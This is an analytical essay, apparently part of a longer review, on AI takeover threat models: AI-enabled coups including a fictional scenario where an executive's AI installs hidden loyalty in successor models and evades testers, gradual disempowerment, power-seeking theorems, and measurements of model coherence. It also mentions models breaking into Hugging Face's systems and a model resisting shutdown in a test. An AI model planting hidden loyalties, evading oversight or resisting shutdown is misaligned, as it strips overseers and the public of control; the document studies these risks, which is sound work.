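Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe the danger from ambitious people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, an AI strategy research institute. They think a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy, with AI that beats the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. The AI of early 2025, when they wrote, was far less capable than this.

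Like a corporate board, even a dictator depends on people who can refuse or talk, as plotters found long before AI. Suppose each accomplice has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the plot, independently of the others. With 1,000 accomplices, the chance that nobody reports it is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

but with ten it is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

AI could make a plot by a few people as powerful as one by many. Each person added to a plot is another who might expose it. Adding a thousand copies of one model wouldn't raise the risk in the same way, because the copies would probably all report the plot or all keep quiet.

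A leader might get such a workforce openly. In one of Forethought's examples, a president argues that military robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. Rushed by a threat of war, the developers train the robots to follow both the law and the president but never settle which takes priority. In another example, a company trains AI engineers to follow any legal instruction, but it turns out that some legal instructions would help someone stage a coup later.

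AI could also be secretly loyal to one person, most likely an executive at a leading AI company, while appearing to serve an army or a ministry. Once a company uses AI to build its next AI, the executive could tell the current systems to build this loyalty into their successors, which an army might be using years later.

The remaining risk is that a few people have much better AI than anyone else. Rising costs, government centralisation or AI that speeds up AI research could leave only one or two leading projects. Within a project, the chief executive or a senior official might insist on access to capabilities that the staff can't use. Barak and Edelman's reassuring assumption that everyone has AI to defend themselves with would then not hold.

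### One coup, stage by stage

Forethought combines all three risks in a fictional scenario. In 2030 the US government puts its most advanced AI development under a single authority, Project Prometheus, and appoints Dr Nathan Reeves to run it. The table shows what the AI does and what the people do.

| Stage | What the AI has to do | What people provide |
|---|---|---|
| The government creates the project | Nothing yet | The decision to centralise, and Reeves's authority |
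| Reeves replaces his researchers with AI that answers only to him | Complete research tasks and follow his instructions | The choice of projects, and correction when the work goes wrong |
| He fears the Pentagon will misuse the technology and asks his AI adviser for help | Answer a question about strategy, in this case by suggesting secret loyalty | The fear, the question and the decision to take the advice |
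| His AI workforce makes all new systems loyal to him | Carry out the order in each generation without leaving signs that testers can find | The order, and the patience to wait |
| The armed forces adopt drones, tanks and communications built this way | Do ordinary military work and remain loyal | Officials' trust, and more patience |
| The president moves toward war, and Reeves orders the robots to surround the White House | Obey one order together | The timing, and a plan for governing afterwards |

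Reeves supplies the long-term goal and does most of the waiting for it to be achieved. None of the AI systems needs a goal about who will be running the country in ten years. In Carlsmith's terms, Reeves has the long motivational horizon, and he judges that taking over is better than the alternatives. He can also correct mistakes, for example by explaining again what he wants when a research system misunderstands him.

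Even Reeves has no plan to seize power at first. He is worried about somebody else, and his adviser suggests the idea of secret loyalty. Davidson and his co-authors think many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. So a takeover might not require anyone, human or machine, to have schemed for years. It would still require an adviser who considers such a plan and has no objection to recommending it.

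The middle stages require the most of the AI. Some secretly loyal systems might behave normally until Reeves gives an order, so they would need no plan of their own. But Forethought compares secretly loyal AI to a human spy, who looks for ways to help without waiting for instructions. An AI spy would have to stay on the same side in every context, judge what would help its principal (the person whose instructions it really follows) and avoid suspicion. Such an AI would resemble the schemer of the classical argument, except that somebody deliberately gave it its goal.

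Davidson expects that developers will be able to make models secretly loyal before models could scheme unaided. In an episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he points out that a schemer has to work out for itself that it is in training, what the tests are and when to act. A developer could have a million capable AIs study those questions and then train the answers into the model. If he is right, evidence that models rarely develop hidden goals by accident is only weak evidence about whether someone could install one on purpose.

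### When the AI is unreliable

Reeves would have little use for an AI whose loyalty lapsed whenever its instructions changed. Davidson told AXRP that the AIs of the time had "somewhat haphazard" personalities, and that it would be very hard to get away with giving one a secret loyalty. If someone kept a copy of the model, a newly invented test might expose the secret loyalty five years later, and employees might find the training data before that.

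Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of specialised AI systems, rather than one chatbot, to run different pieces of equipment. The plotters' AI would have to design them so that they all ultimately obeyed the same people. Military contractors would check the designs, if only because they worry about foreign spies, and Davidson thinks it might be impossible to get such designs past them. A head of state has an easier job, because he can argue in public that the army's AI should obey him and so has less to hide.

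However, a coup doesn't need every system to be reliable. Davidson suggests that 10 per cent of military AI might be enough if it was loyal to the plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing during the crisis. Confusion among the rest would then help the plotter, who needs good execution coherence only in a minority of the systems and only at one moment.

A well-trained AI might also refuse to help with a coup. Forethought recommends that developers train models to refuse such requests and let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several developers and make sure no single person can command enough of it to seize power. Reliable refusals could even be better protection than reluctant soldiers, since if one copy of a model refused, the others probably would too.

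The model has to recognise what it is helping with, which is difficult because lobbying is legal and people look for security flaws in order to fix them. The authors note that misuse might become apparent only over many sessions. A model that doesn't remember earlier sessions is unlikely to notice, so developers would have to keep logs and review them. Short-sightedness makes a model unlikely to scheme, but it also makes the model worse at preventing misuse by its user.

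### When the leader loses control of the AI

A leader who replaces his army with machines has nobody to turn to if the machines stop obeying. Davidson accepts this, and told the AXRP podcast that if a president wrongly believes his AI shares his aims, the coup can still succeed, but the president will have prepared the way for an AI takeover. A coup can work without anyone solving the alignment problem if the AI follows orders for long enough.

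Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, hoped that this danger would deter plotters. Anyone who had given an AI a secret loyalty would know that such loyalties are possible, and might wonder whether the AI was really loyal to itself. Even a one-in-twenty chance of that seems a bad bet for a company head who already has a comfortable life. Davidson doubted this because the company might have trained the AI to pass outsiders' tests while keeping better tests for itself. It might also be deploying the AI everywhere already, in which case a coup would add little to a risk it had accepted. But he granted that a plotter would want to get the AI into the army faster than rival companies could, so a company worried about misalignment would have a reason to hold back.

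Readers discussed the same question when the authors presented their report online. One argued that a human coup might be fairly good if rule by a person is only a tenth as bad as rule by AI and prevents AI rule by ending the race to build more powerful systems. Another commenter, apparently one of the authors, replied that a coup could make an AI takeover much easier. The leader has to trust the AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily use people to guard it, since most people oppose what he is doing. If the AI still hands him the power, it was probably well aligned, and an AI takeover was unlikely to begin with.

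Another reader doubted that a successful coup would show even that much, since a misaligned AI might keep the leader in place while foreign governments prefer dealing with a human, and remove him later. The author's side replied that whether a person or an AI has taken over is then partly a matter of definition. Either would count as a takeover here if nobody else could reverse it.

The difference matters more for the question of coherence. An AI that obeys for years because it intends to eventually keep the power for itself must have a lasting goal and wait for its chance, like Bostrom's planner. But the leader could also lose control because his robots misread an order or a software update changed how they respond to him, and there would be no human soldiers left to correct the problem.

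Gaining control over humanity's future takes more than seizing one country. Forethought argues that very fast AI progress could let the leading country dominate all the others, so a coup there might lead to control of the world. It also suggests that the new rulers could stay in power indefinitely by having AI preserve and pursue their goals far into the future. For the coup, Reeves needs AI that follows orders well. He can supply the patience and correct mistakes while he is alive, but after his death a person would have to inherit the project, or the AI would have to carry it on alone. A regime that lasted for centuries without human heirs would therefore need something much closer to a coherent long-horizon optimizer.

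### Losing control without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control permanently even if no AI sought power and each one did what its users asked. Markets and governments serve people fairly well today, partly because people can vote and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think these institutions' dependence on people to run them matters more, though it is less visible. A state funded by taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them. It also relies on its soldiers, so it can't mistreat their families too badly.

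States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them. If governments came to live on taxes from AI companies, and AI also did the work of their police and civil servants, most countries might become less responsive to their citizens too.

Something similar could happen in the economy. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of US national income for over a century. Imagine that AI makes the economy ten times as large while the share going to wages falls to 6 per cent. Measured against the size of the old economy, total wages would be

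10 × 0.06 = 0.6

which is exactly what they were before. Workers would be no poorer, and the growth figures would look marvellous, but a strike or boycott would matter much less. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the absolute version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

Competition pushes companies and countries to hand decisions to AI. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals. Some remedies could make matters worse elsewhere. For example, if the government taxed AI and gave everybody an income, people would depend on the state for money at a time when it no longer needed them.

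Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He attributes it to trial and error working best on goals that people can measure quickly. An AI can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying different messages and seeing which ones work, but it can't learn that way to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Police forces might use AI to reduce reported crime and find, years later, that it was doing so by suppressing complaints. Christiano expects people to correct such problems for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and people have to leave them to AI as well.

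Christiano worries that a society full of AI with short-term goals would get very good at whatever people can check and neglect everything else. This is a problem for anyone who, like Barak and Edelman, finds short-term goals reassuring.

The second half of Christiano's essay requires more of the AI. He imagines systems that seek influence for themselves and make themselves useful until a war or a serious cyberattack leaves people unable to recover. A single model that did this would need a lasting goal, much as in the treacherous turn. But he also includes patterns spread across many agents, such as a corrupt bureaucracy or a company obsessed with growth. A company can keep expanding for a century even if no employee stays for more than forty years. If only the organisations that gain influence survive, they may look as though they had planned to gain it.

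Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, focuses on this kind of persistence in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others carry on and he catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still reaches the restaurant. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because the result doesn't depend much on which agent does what.

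His main example of a dangerous one is the "production web". In it, companies automate their management because automated companies make faster and better deals. They begin to trade mainly with one another, and after a few years they need hardly any people. Everything is cheap, so it is hard to prove harm in court. By the time people agree that something is wrong, the companies' facilities are well defended and everyone relies on them. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

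Critch tells three versions of the story. In one, companies automate managers first. In another, they automate engineers first. In the third, banks automate themselves to avoid losing their business to digital currencies. All three end the same way because competition to produce drives them, so shutting down one company or fixing one model would not change the outcome. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch later estimated a 50 per cent chance, on top of other risks, that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to extinction. The stories don't establish that figure, which is his personal judgement.

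The AI in these accounts needs to be good at its job, and someone has to keep giving it jobs. It doesn't need a consistent ranking of outcomes or a goal that survives a change of instructions. If a purchasing system were so inconsistent that it lost a lot of money, its owner would put a person back in charge, which would slow the process down. But a system could be quite inconsistent and still work better than the person.

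### Whether people could turn back

If nobody is trying to take control, it seems people should be able to notice what is happening and stop. Critics of the production web ask why a company whose AI really served its shareholders would destroy the shareholders' drinking water. Such a company could be as automated as its rivals and still spend its profits on what its owners wanted. AI advisers could explain to voters what was going wrong, voters could change the law, and courts could deal with companies that broke it.

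*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that all of humanity could lose power even if AI did what people wanted, but guesses that this is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing over decisions must be bad, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. I find both points somewhat persuasive. If a loyal AI manages my pension better than I would, I have not obviously lost anything, as long as I can dismiss it.

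Kulveit and colleagues don't think loyal AI would be enough, because people can fail to act together even when each of them gets good advice. A fisherman's perfectly loyal AI adviser might tell him, correctly, that fishing less would ruin him without saving the fish. But AI could also help the fishermen negotiate a limit and catch anyone who broke it, so the argument depends on whether AI helps competition or cooperation more, which nobody knows.

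It also depends on how much restraint would cost. Suppose one country keeps people in charge and grows by 3 per cent a year, while its rival hands more decisions to AI and grows by 6 per cent. After 25 years the rival has gained on it by a factor of

(1.06 / 1.03)²⁵ ≈ 2

Many countries live safely beside neighbours twice their size. But if a rival's economy grew by 30 per cent a year until it was more than 300 times as large as a more cautious country's, the cautious country's independence might depend on the rival's goodwill. Competition therefore makes restraint nearly impossible only if AI brings growth that fast or a comparable military advantage.

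Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual decline leave out conflict. In these accounts, feedback always makes things worse and people put up little resistance. He thinks history makes such passivity unlikely. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and in 2023 American screenwriters went on strike partly over AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Countries also differ so much in their laws and politics that he expects several different outcomes instead of one worldwide decline.

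This seems right about the early stages. It is less clear that resistance would succeed, and Jedlička himself notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform but thinks they would be poorly directed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and suppress it. Strikes are also most effective while employers still need the strikers, so people would do better to act early, when the harm is least obvious.

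Conflict could also lead to a coup. Forethought says job losses and social turmoil are among the factors that would make coups more likely. A leader who promised to restore order and had a loyal AI police force might end the gradual decline by seizing control.

In AXRP (2021), Christiano argues that reversal becomes impossible once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no alternative to the system, and it clearly could stop them if they tried to go back. Almost everyone active in the world, counting the AIs, would by then oppose going back. In this account the AIs resist reversal, which the production web does not strictly require. They might resist just by doing their jobs, as when a security system keeps out a protester who wants to switch off a factory.

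### Whether to call it takeover

"Takeover" suggests that someone took control, so the word may not fit a gradual loss of control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, involving many agents and no single defining event. Kulveit and colleagues contrast their scenario with abrupt takeover. Their scenario also falls outside Carlsmith's argument, in which humanity loses power because AI systems seek it.

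A takeover in the sense used here requires only control that others can't reverse, whether or not anyone sought it. The production web scenario meets that definition because it ends with automated companies deciding how to use the world's resources and people unable to stop them. One reader of Christiano's essay complained that its tone had misled journalists into imagining a future without robot armies, when any effective army by then would consist of robots. People who had lost control peacefully would still face those armies if they tried to take it back.

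The earlier stages don't count as takeover. People who earn 6 per cent of national income and rarely overrule their AI advisers have lost influence, but they can still change course if enough of them agree to. It also wouldn't be takeover if power were so scattered that neither people nor AI systems could direct events, though humanity might be as badly off as it would be under a takeover.

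## Whether imperfectly rational systems still tend to seek power

Humanity could lose control to a coup leader or an automated economy without any AI seeking power. In the other takeover scenarios the AI does seek power, and the usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that power helps with most goals. Bostrom made this claim about agents that reason well about how to achieve their goals. Today's models often reason badly, so it matters whether power-seeking depends on reasoning well. Several researchers have tried to settle this question mathematically.

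### Why the best plan usually keeps options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorems. They concern an agent in a simple world with a finite number of states. Each action moves the agent to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and each state has a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An optimal policy earns as much reward as possible, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ at each step.

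On their definition, an agent has more power in a state if it could do better from there, on average, across many different reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction at the front keeps the total on the scale of a single step's reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A shut-down agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average value of that state's reward. If it could settle in whichever of two states was better, its power would be 2/3, the average value of the larger of the two rewards.

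Turner and his co-authors prove that, in worlds with certain symmetries, the action that leaves more options open is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if you reshuffle any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, the action with more options is optimal in at least as many of the reshuffled versions as the other action. In Pac-Man, for instance, meeting a ghost ends the game, much as being switched off would end an AI system's activity. If the rewards can be anything, rather than the game's usual score, avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions.

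The Pac-Man result applies to an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run. If the discount factor γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next state and has no particular reason to head for the part of the world with more options. So the theorems, or at least the strongest ones, assume an agent that cares about the distant future.

The result is also not true by definition. In one example, a junction leads to three possible final states, while a shorter route leads to only two of them. The junction gives more power (3/4 against 2/3). But for two-thirds of goals, the best of the three states is one that the shorter route reaches sooner, so going through the junction only adds delay.

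Turner and colleagues warn that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite worlds and don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. Trained systems rarely act optimally on complicated tasks.

### Doing without optimality

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a much weaker property, retargetability. A decision rule is retargetable if changing its parameters changes which outcome it picks. The parameters might be the values an agent gives to outcomes, or the reward function that developers train it on. More exactly, a rule is retargetable from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some reshuffling of the parameters turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If n different reshufflings do this without ever producing the same setting twice, at least n times as many settings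 favour B as favour A.

In the smallest case, one action leads to outcome a, and another keeps both b1 and b2 open. In Pac-Man, a could be the ghost, and b1 and b2 a cherry and an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. In two of them a is worth 10, and a maximiser takes the first action. In the other four, b1 or b2 is worth 10, and it takes the second. Swapping a's value with that of either b1 or b2 turns any assignment that favours a into one that doesn't, so n is 2 here.

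A noisy chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to

e^(u/T)

where u is the outcome's value and T sets the amount of noise. The table shows how often various rules take the second action. Each of the middle columns covers two of the six assignments, since b1 and b2 can trade places.

| Decision rule | a is worth 10 | a is worth 5 | a is worth 0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
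| Picks the best outcome | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Slightly noisy (T = 1) | 1% | 99% | 100% | 67% |
| Very noisy (T = 10) | 49% | 69% | 81% | 67% |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| Picks the worst outcome | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Ignores values and picks an outcome at random | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Ignores values and picks an action at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

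(The rule that settles for anything worth at least 3 strictly favours the second action in two of the six cases and is evenly split in the other four. The paper's caption claims four of six, but its own figures show two.)

The averages agree because each outcome is best, middling and worst equally often over the six assignments. A rule that picks one of the three outcomes without a built-in bias toward any of them must therefore pick outcome a one time in three on average, however irrational the rule is. Noise makes the choice depend less on the values, but it doesn't change the average.

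So a system can show this tendency without being optimal, or even wanting power. In the table, a rule that picks outcomes at random takes the second action more often just because that action can lead to two of the three outcomes. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that choose a plan partly because they predict it will bring them power, which is a much stronger condition.

### Choosing a destination at random, or a turn

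The last two rules in the table both ignore values, but only the one that picks an outcome favours the second action. Turner and Tadepalli compare turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination, which still takes the competence to get there.

Where the noise enters therefore matters. In the table, the very noisy chooser picks an outcome and then always reaches it. Suppose instead that it is equally noisy at each fork. At the first fork, it compares a with what it would get, on average, from its own unreliable choice between b1 and b2. Averaged over the six assignments, it takes the second action only 53 per cent of the time, barely more often than if it chose at random.

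In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts on a platform and has five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose every other action is fatal. If a rule picks the action with the highest immediate reward, the player will climb down for only about one in five reward functions, and so tends to die. If the rule instead picks actions by what will be on the screen a thousand steps later, the player tends to survive, because many more screens are possible for a player who is still alive. Both rules are retargetable, the first over actions and the second over eventual outcomes.

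The 2022 result depends little on preference coherence, since a system can be noisy about what it wants and still tend to seek power. But for this tendency to lead to power, the system has to choose based on eventual outcomes and be able to reach the one it chooses. That requires execution coherence and a motivational horizon long enough for power to be useful.

Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, so changing the reward could not send it elsewhere. A better algorithm could learn to fetch either a key in the first room or a sword from another room, so the agent would stay if the key were worth more and leave if the sword were. This expectation seems reasonable, because companies want training methods they can use for many different tasks.

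The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that always picks *a*, whatever the values, because such a rule is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli call it "stubborn". If *a* is letting people switch the system off, developers would like their models to be stubborn about *a* and flexible about everything else. A model could be easy to retarget from poetry to programming even if no retargeting would make it resist shutdown. The theorem doesn't address whether training can reliably produce such a model.

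### From most goals to a catastrophe

Even if most goals favour keeping options open, an argument for catastrophe needs several more steps. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the leading defences of instrumental convergence don't establish that catastrophe would follow. Showing that power helps with many goals doesn't show that many agents would pursue it. The takeover argument also needs them to pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

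One common defence is that developers will probably fail to give AI exactly the goals they intended, so some AI will be misaligned. Thorstad replies that misalignment can be harmless, as in a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. He notes that many examples of training gone wrong come from very simple systems, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

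That is rather weak evidence, since a model may not do what it says it would. For example, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong.

Thorstad's case against the theorems is stronger. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An AI that wanted to save the whales would also seek power in this sense, and might never harm anyone. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

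In one objection, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland. An agent can never leave Dreamland, but it can move freely there among a huge number of harmless states in which it counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. That would mean we could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which seems absurd.

The same thing happens in the smallest case if one splits outcome a into a1, a2 and a3. There are now five outcomes, three of them on the first side, so a maximiser takes the first action for three-fifths of the possible rankings instead of one-third, though nothing important has changed. It seems right to reply that hardly any real goal would depend on which sheep the agent was counting, but then one has to know which differences are likely to matter to an AI's goals before one can count outcomes.

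Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. He would be a robber if the two numbers were swapped, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most of the reshuffled rankings put a crime first, but he is no more dangerous than before. Belrose and Pope made a similar objection to counting possible goals. Thorstad focuses on the theorem about optimal policies, but his objection applies equally to retargetability, which also counts reshuffled settings.

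Thorstad also suggests that even an imperfectly trained superintelligence could work out that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. This is less convincing, because a system could understand human values without sharing them, as a con man can with his victims' values. Thorstad's objection to the counting doesn't depend on this suggestion, though. It only requires that training makes some goals much more likely than others.

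### When the prize is near-absolute power

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to identify what is true in the instrumental convergence thesis. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals we know almost nothing about. He rules out only indifference between all outcomes, and assumes that any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values reshuffled. On his definition, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

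If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. Survival is an example, because an agent that survives could always do nothing, which would have roughly the same effect as having died. Tarsney shows that if the better position lets the agent shift the odds a little further in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will even take some risk to reach it.

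Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, so neither position may count as more powerful. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving a 1/3 chance of each of the others. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving a 1/6 chance of each of the others. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome prefers the first position, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about a single outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict every such choice without more information about the agent's goals.

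Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, is different because no expected-utility maximiser could do better with anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Power-seeking is therefore most predictable in an agent that has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, unless its peaceful prospects are already very good or the attempt would sacrifice much of what it values. In a world of many powerful rivals, where seizing power is risky and means giving up other things, instrumental convergence is a much weaker guide to what an agent will do. In Carlsmith's formula for incentives, too, a small chance of success makes a takeover less attractive.

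Power need not come at anyone's expense either. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and peppers, but each would go along with anything another friend suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. An AI's power threatens ours only if the AI wants something different from what we want and doesn't defer to us.

Tarsney's results assume expected-utility maximisers, so they don't directly cover inconsistent systems. Extra options can't hurt a perfect maximiser, but they can hurt an agent that uses them badly. Turner and colleagues point out that you could in principle choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery. Suppose near-absolute power is worth 100 to an AI that uses it well and nothing to one that bungles it, and a peaceful life is worth 70. An AI that expects a 60 per cent chance of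 using power well values it at 60, so it should stay peaceful, much as some people bar themselves from casinos. An AI that wrongly put that chance above 70 per cent would still take the power, so unreliability makes power less attractive only to a system that knows it is unreliable.

### Whether extreme power is worth the trouble

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) discusses an objection by Nate Sharadin, who argues that gathering extreme amounts of power doesn't generally serve a goal better than gathering moderate amounts. Disempowering humanity also has drawbacks, and an AI may have more direct ways to achieve its goal. For example, a system whose goal is to design a better battery would probably do well to study chemistry.

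Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that the benefits of disempowering humanity would be very high, and the drawbacks small for a sufficiently superior AI. They also expect developers to build AI with open-ended goals. An empire would be of little use for a goal like "have fun tonight", but "maximize pleasure" has no limit in time or space. An AI with a more direct way to pursue its goal could still seek power too, just as people who know they need water to stay alive also look after their health in other ways.

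The reply works best for an AI that is far stronger than everyone else and has goals that are never finished. An AI with strong rivals couldn't safely pursue power as a side project, because a failed attempt might lead people to shut it down, which would also end its work on the battery. So the disagreement over whether seeking power is worthwhile depends more on the AI's relative strength and how far ahead its goals extend than on how rational it is.

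They also consider the possibility that advanced AI will act on competing habits triggered by different situations, much as Belrose and Pope suspect. They answer that a system can fall short of ideal rationality and still respond to the usefulness of power. Training that doesn't explicitly teach planning can still produce a network that plans. Even a system that doesn't plan might have habits that training selected because they worked, and some of these could involve gathering resources.

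This shows that habits don't guarantee safety. But a habit that was rewarded in training won't necessarily extend to seizing a government, which the system has never tried. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also cite as support the theorem that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions. This again raises Thorstad's question of which reward functions and goals training will produce.

### A tendency is not a forecast

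In the smallest case, suppose training makes each of the two assignments in which a is best ten times as likely as each of the other four. A maximiser then takes the second action with probability

4 / (2 × 10 + 4) ≈ 0.17

even though four of the six assignments still favour that action. The theorem is true in both cases, because it counts assignments without saying how likely they are. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this. They note that some reshufflings may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, although they think it may be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

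Training could also make power-seeking more likely. If developers reward models mostly for finishing hard tasks, and models that keep their options open finish more of them, the resulting goals and habits could favour power more often than they would if all possible goals and habits were equally likely.

The theorems show that, for a retargetable decision rule, more of the reshuffled settings favour the larger set of outcomes than the smaller one. This is enough to refute the argument that a model is safe merely because it is noisy or doesn't maximise anything. The theorems don't give the probability that a particular trained model will seek power. That probability depends on what training has taught the model to aim at and how reliably it pursues that aim.

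## Whether the errors and preferences of stronger models are more consistent

Critics who think trained models are too inconsistent to take over are mostly describing existing models. Their argument will get weaker if models become more consistent as they become more capable. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google, proposed the opposite. According to his "hot mess" theory, the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. Humans, for example, seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they often resolve to save money and then spend it.

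### A survey on intelligence and coherence

Sohl-Dickstein tested the theory by asking people he knew. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

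Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study, and its results are only suggestive. All eleven raters were acquaintances with similar scientific training, and the six who ranked coherence disagreed sharply with one another. The instructions probably contributed by combining three questions: how well a single fixed utility function explained the entity's behaviour, how consistent its goals were, and how far it undermined itself. Google does badly on the first question, where a thermostat does well, because it pursues many unrelated projects, but it could still do well on the third because those projects needn't interfere with each other. The raters may also have found it harder to tell what the more intelligent creatures were trying to do. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds some of Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak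 to give his conclusions much support.

A system can also become more effective while becoming less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein suggested that a system's effectiveness is roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. If ability rises from 10 to 100 while the fraction falls from 0.8 to 0.4, effectiveness rises from 8 to 40.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

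Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced opinions about language models with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, was one of the team. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The measure is the total variance across a set of questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

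The simplest case is a test that a model either passes or fails. Suppose it passes in a share m of its attempts. Its average score is then 1 − m short of a perfect 1, so bias² is (1 − m)². The variance is m(1 − m), and the two add up to 1 − m. Error incoherence is therefore

m(1 − m) / (1 − m) = m

which is just the pass rate. Hägele and colleagues use this version for programming tasks, where each task has a set of tests. (For multiple-choice questions they mainly use a measure based on the logarithms of probabilities, but squared distances gave similar results.)

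Here are three imaginary models, each facing 1,000 tests.

| Model | Average failures | Error incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the same wrong answer to every test | 1,000 | 0 |
| Passes each test 99% of the time and fails at random | 10 | 0.99 |
| Does the same on 999 tests, but always fails the last one | 11 | 0.90 |

The first model is useless, and its perfectly consistent errors don't make it a threat. The second is excellent, even though nearly all of its error is scatter. If the last test checks whether a model will let people switch it off, the third is the one to worry about, because it resists every time. Its error incoherence is still 0.90 because random mistakes on the other tests make up most of its total error.

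### Longer reasoning and larger models

The team tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These counted as frontier reasoning models when the team did the work in the summer of 2025, but developers have since released much stronger ones. The tasks included graduate-level science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), 500 software problems from SWE-Bench, and questions about safety. On one question about being disconnected, which the team chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two answers on almost every attempt.

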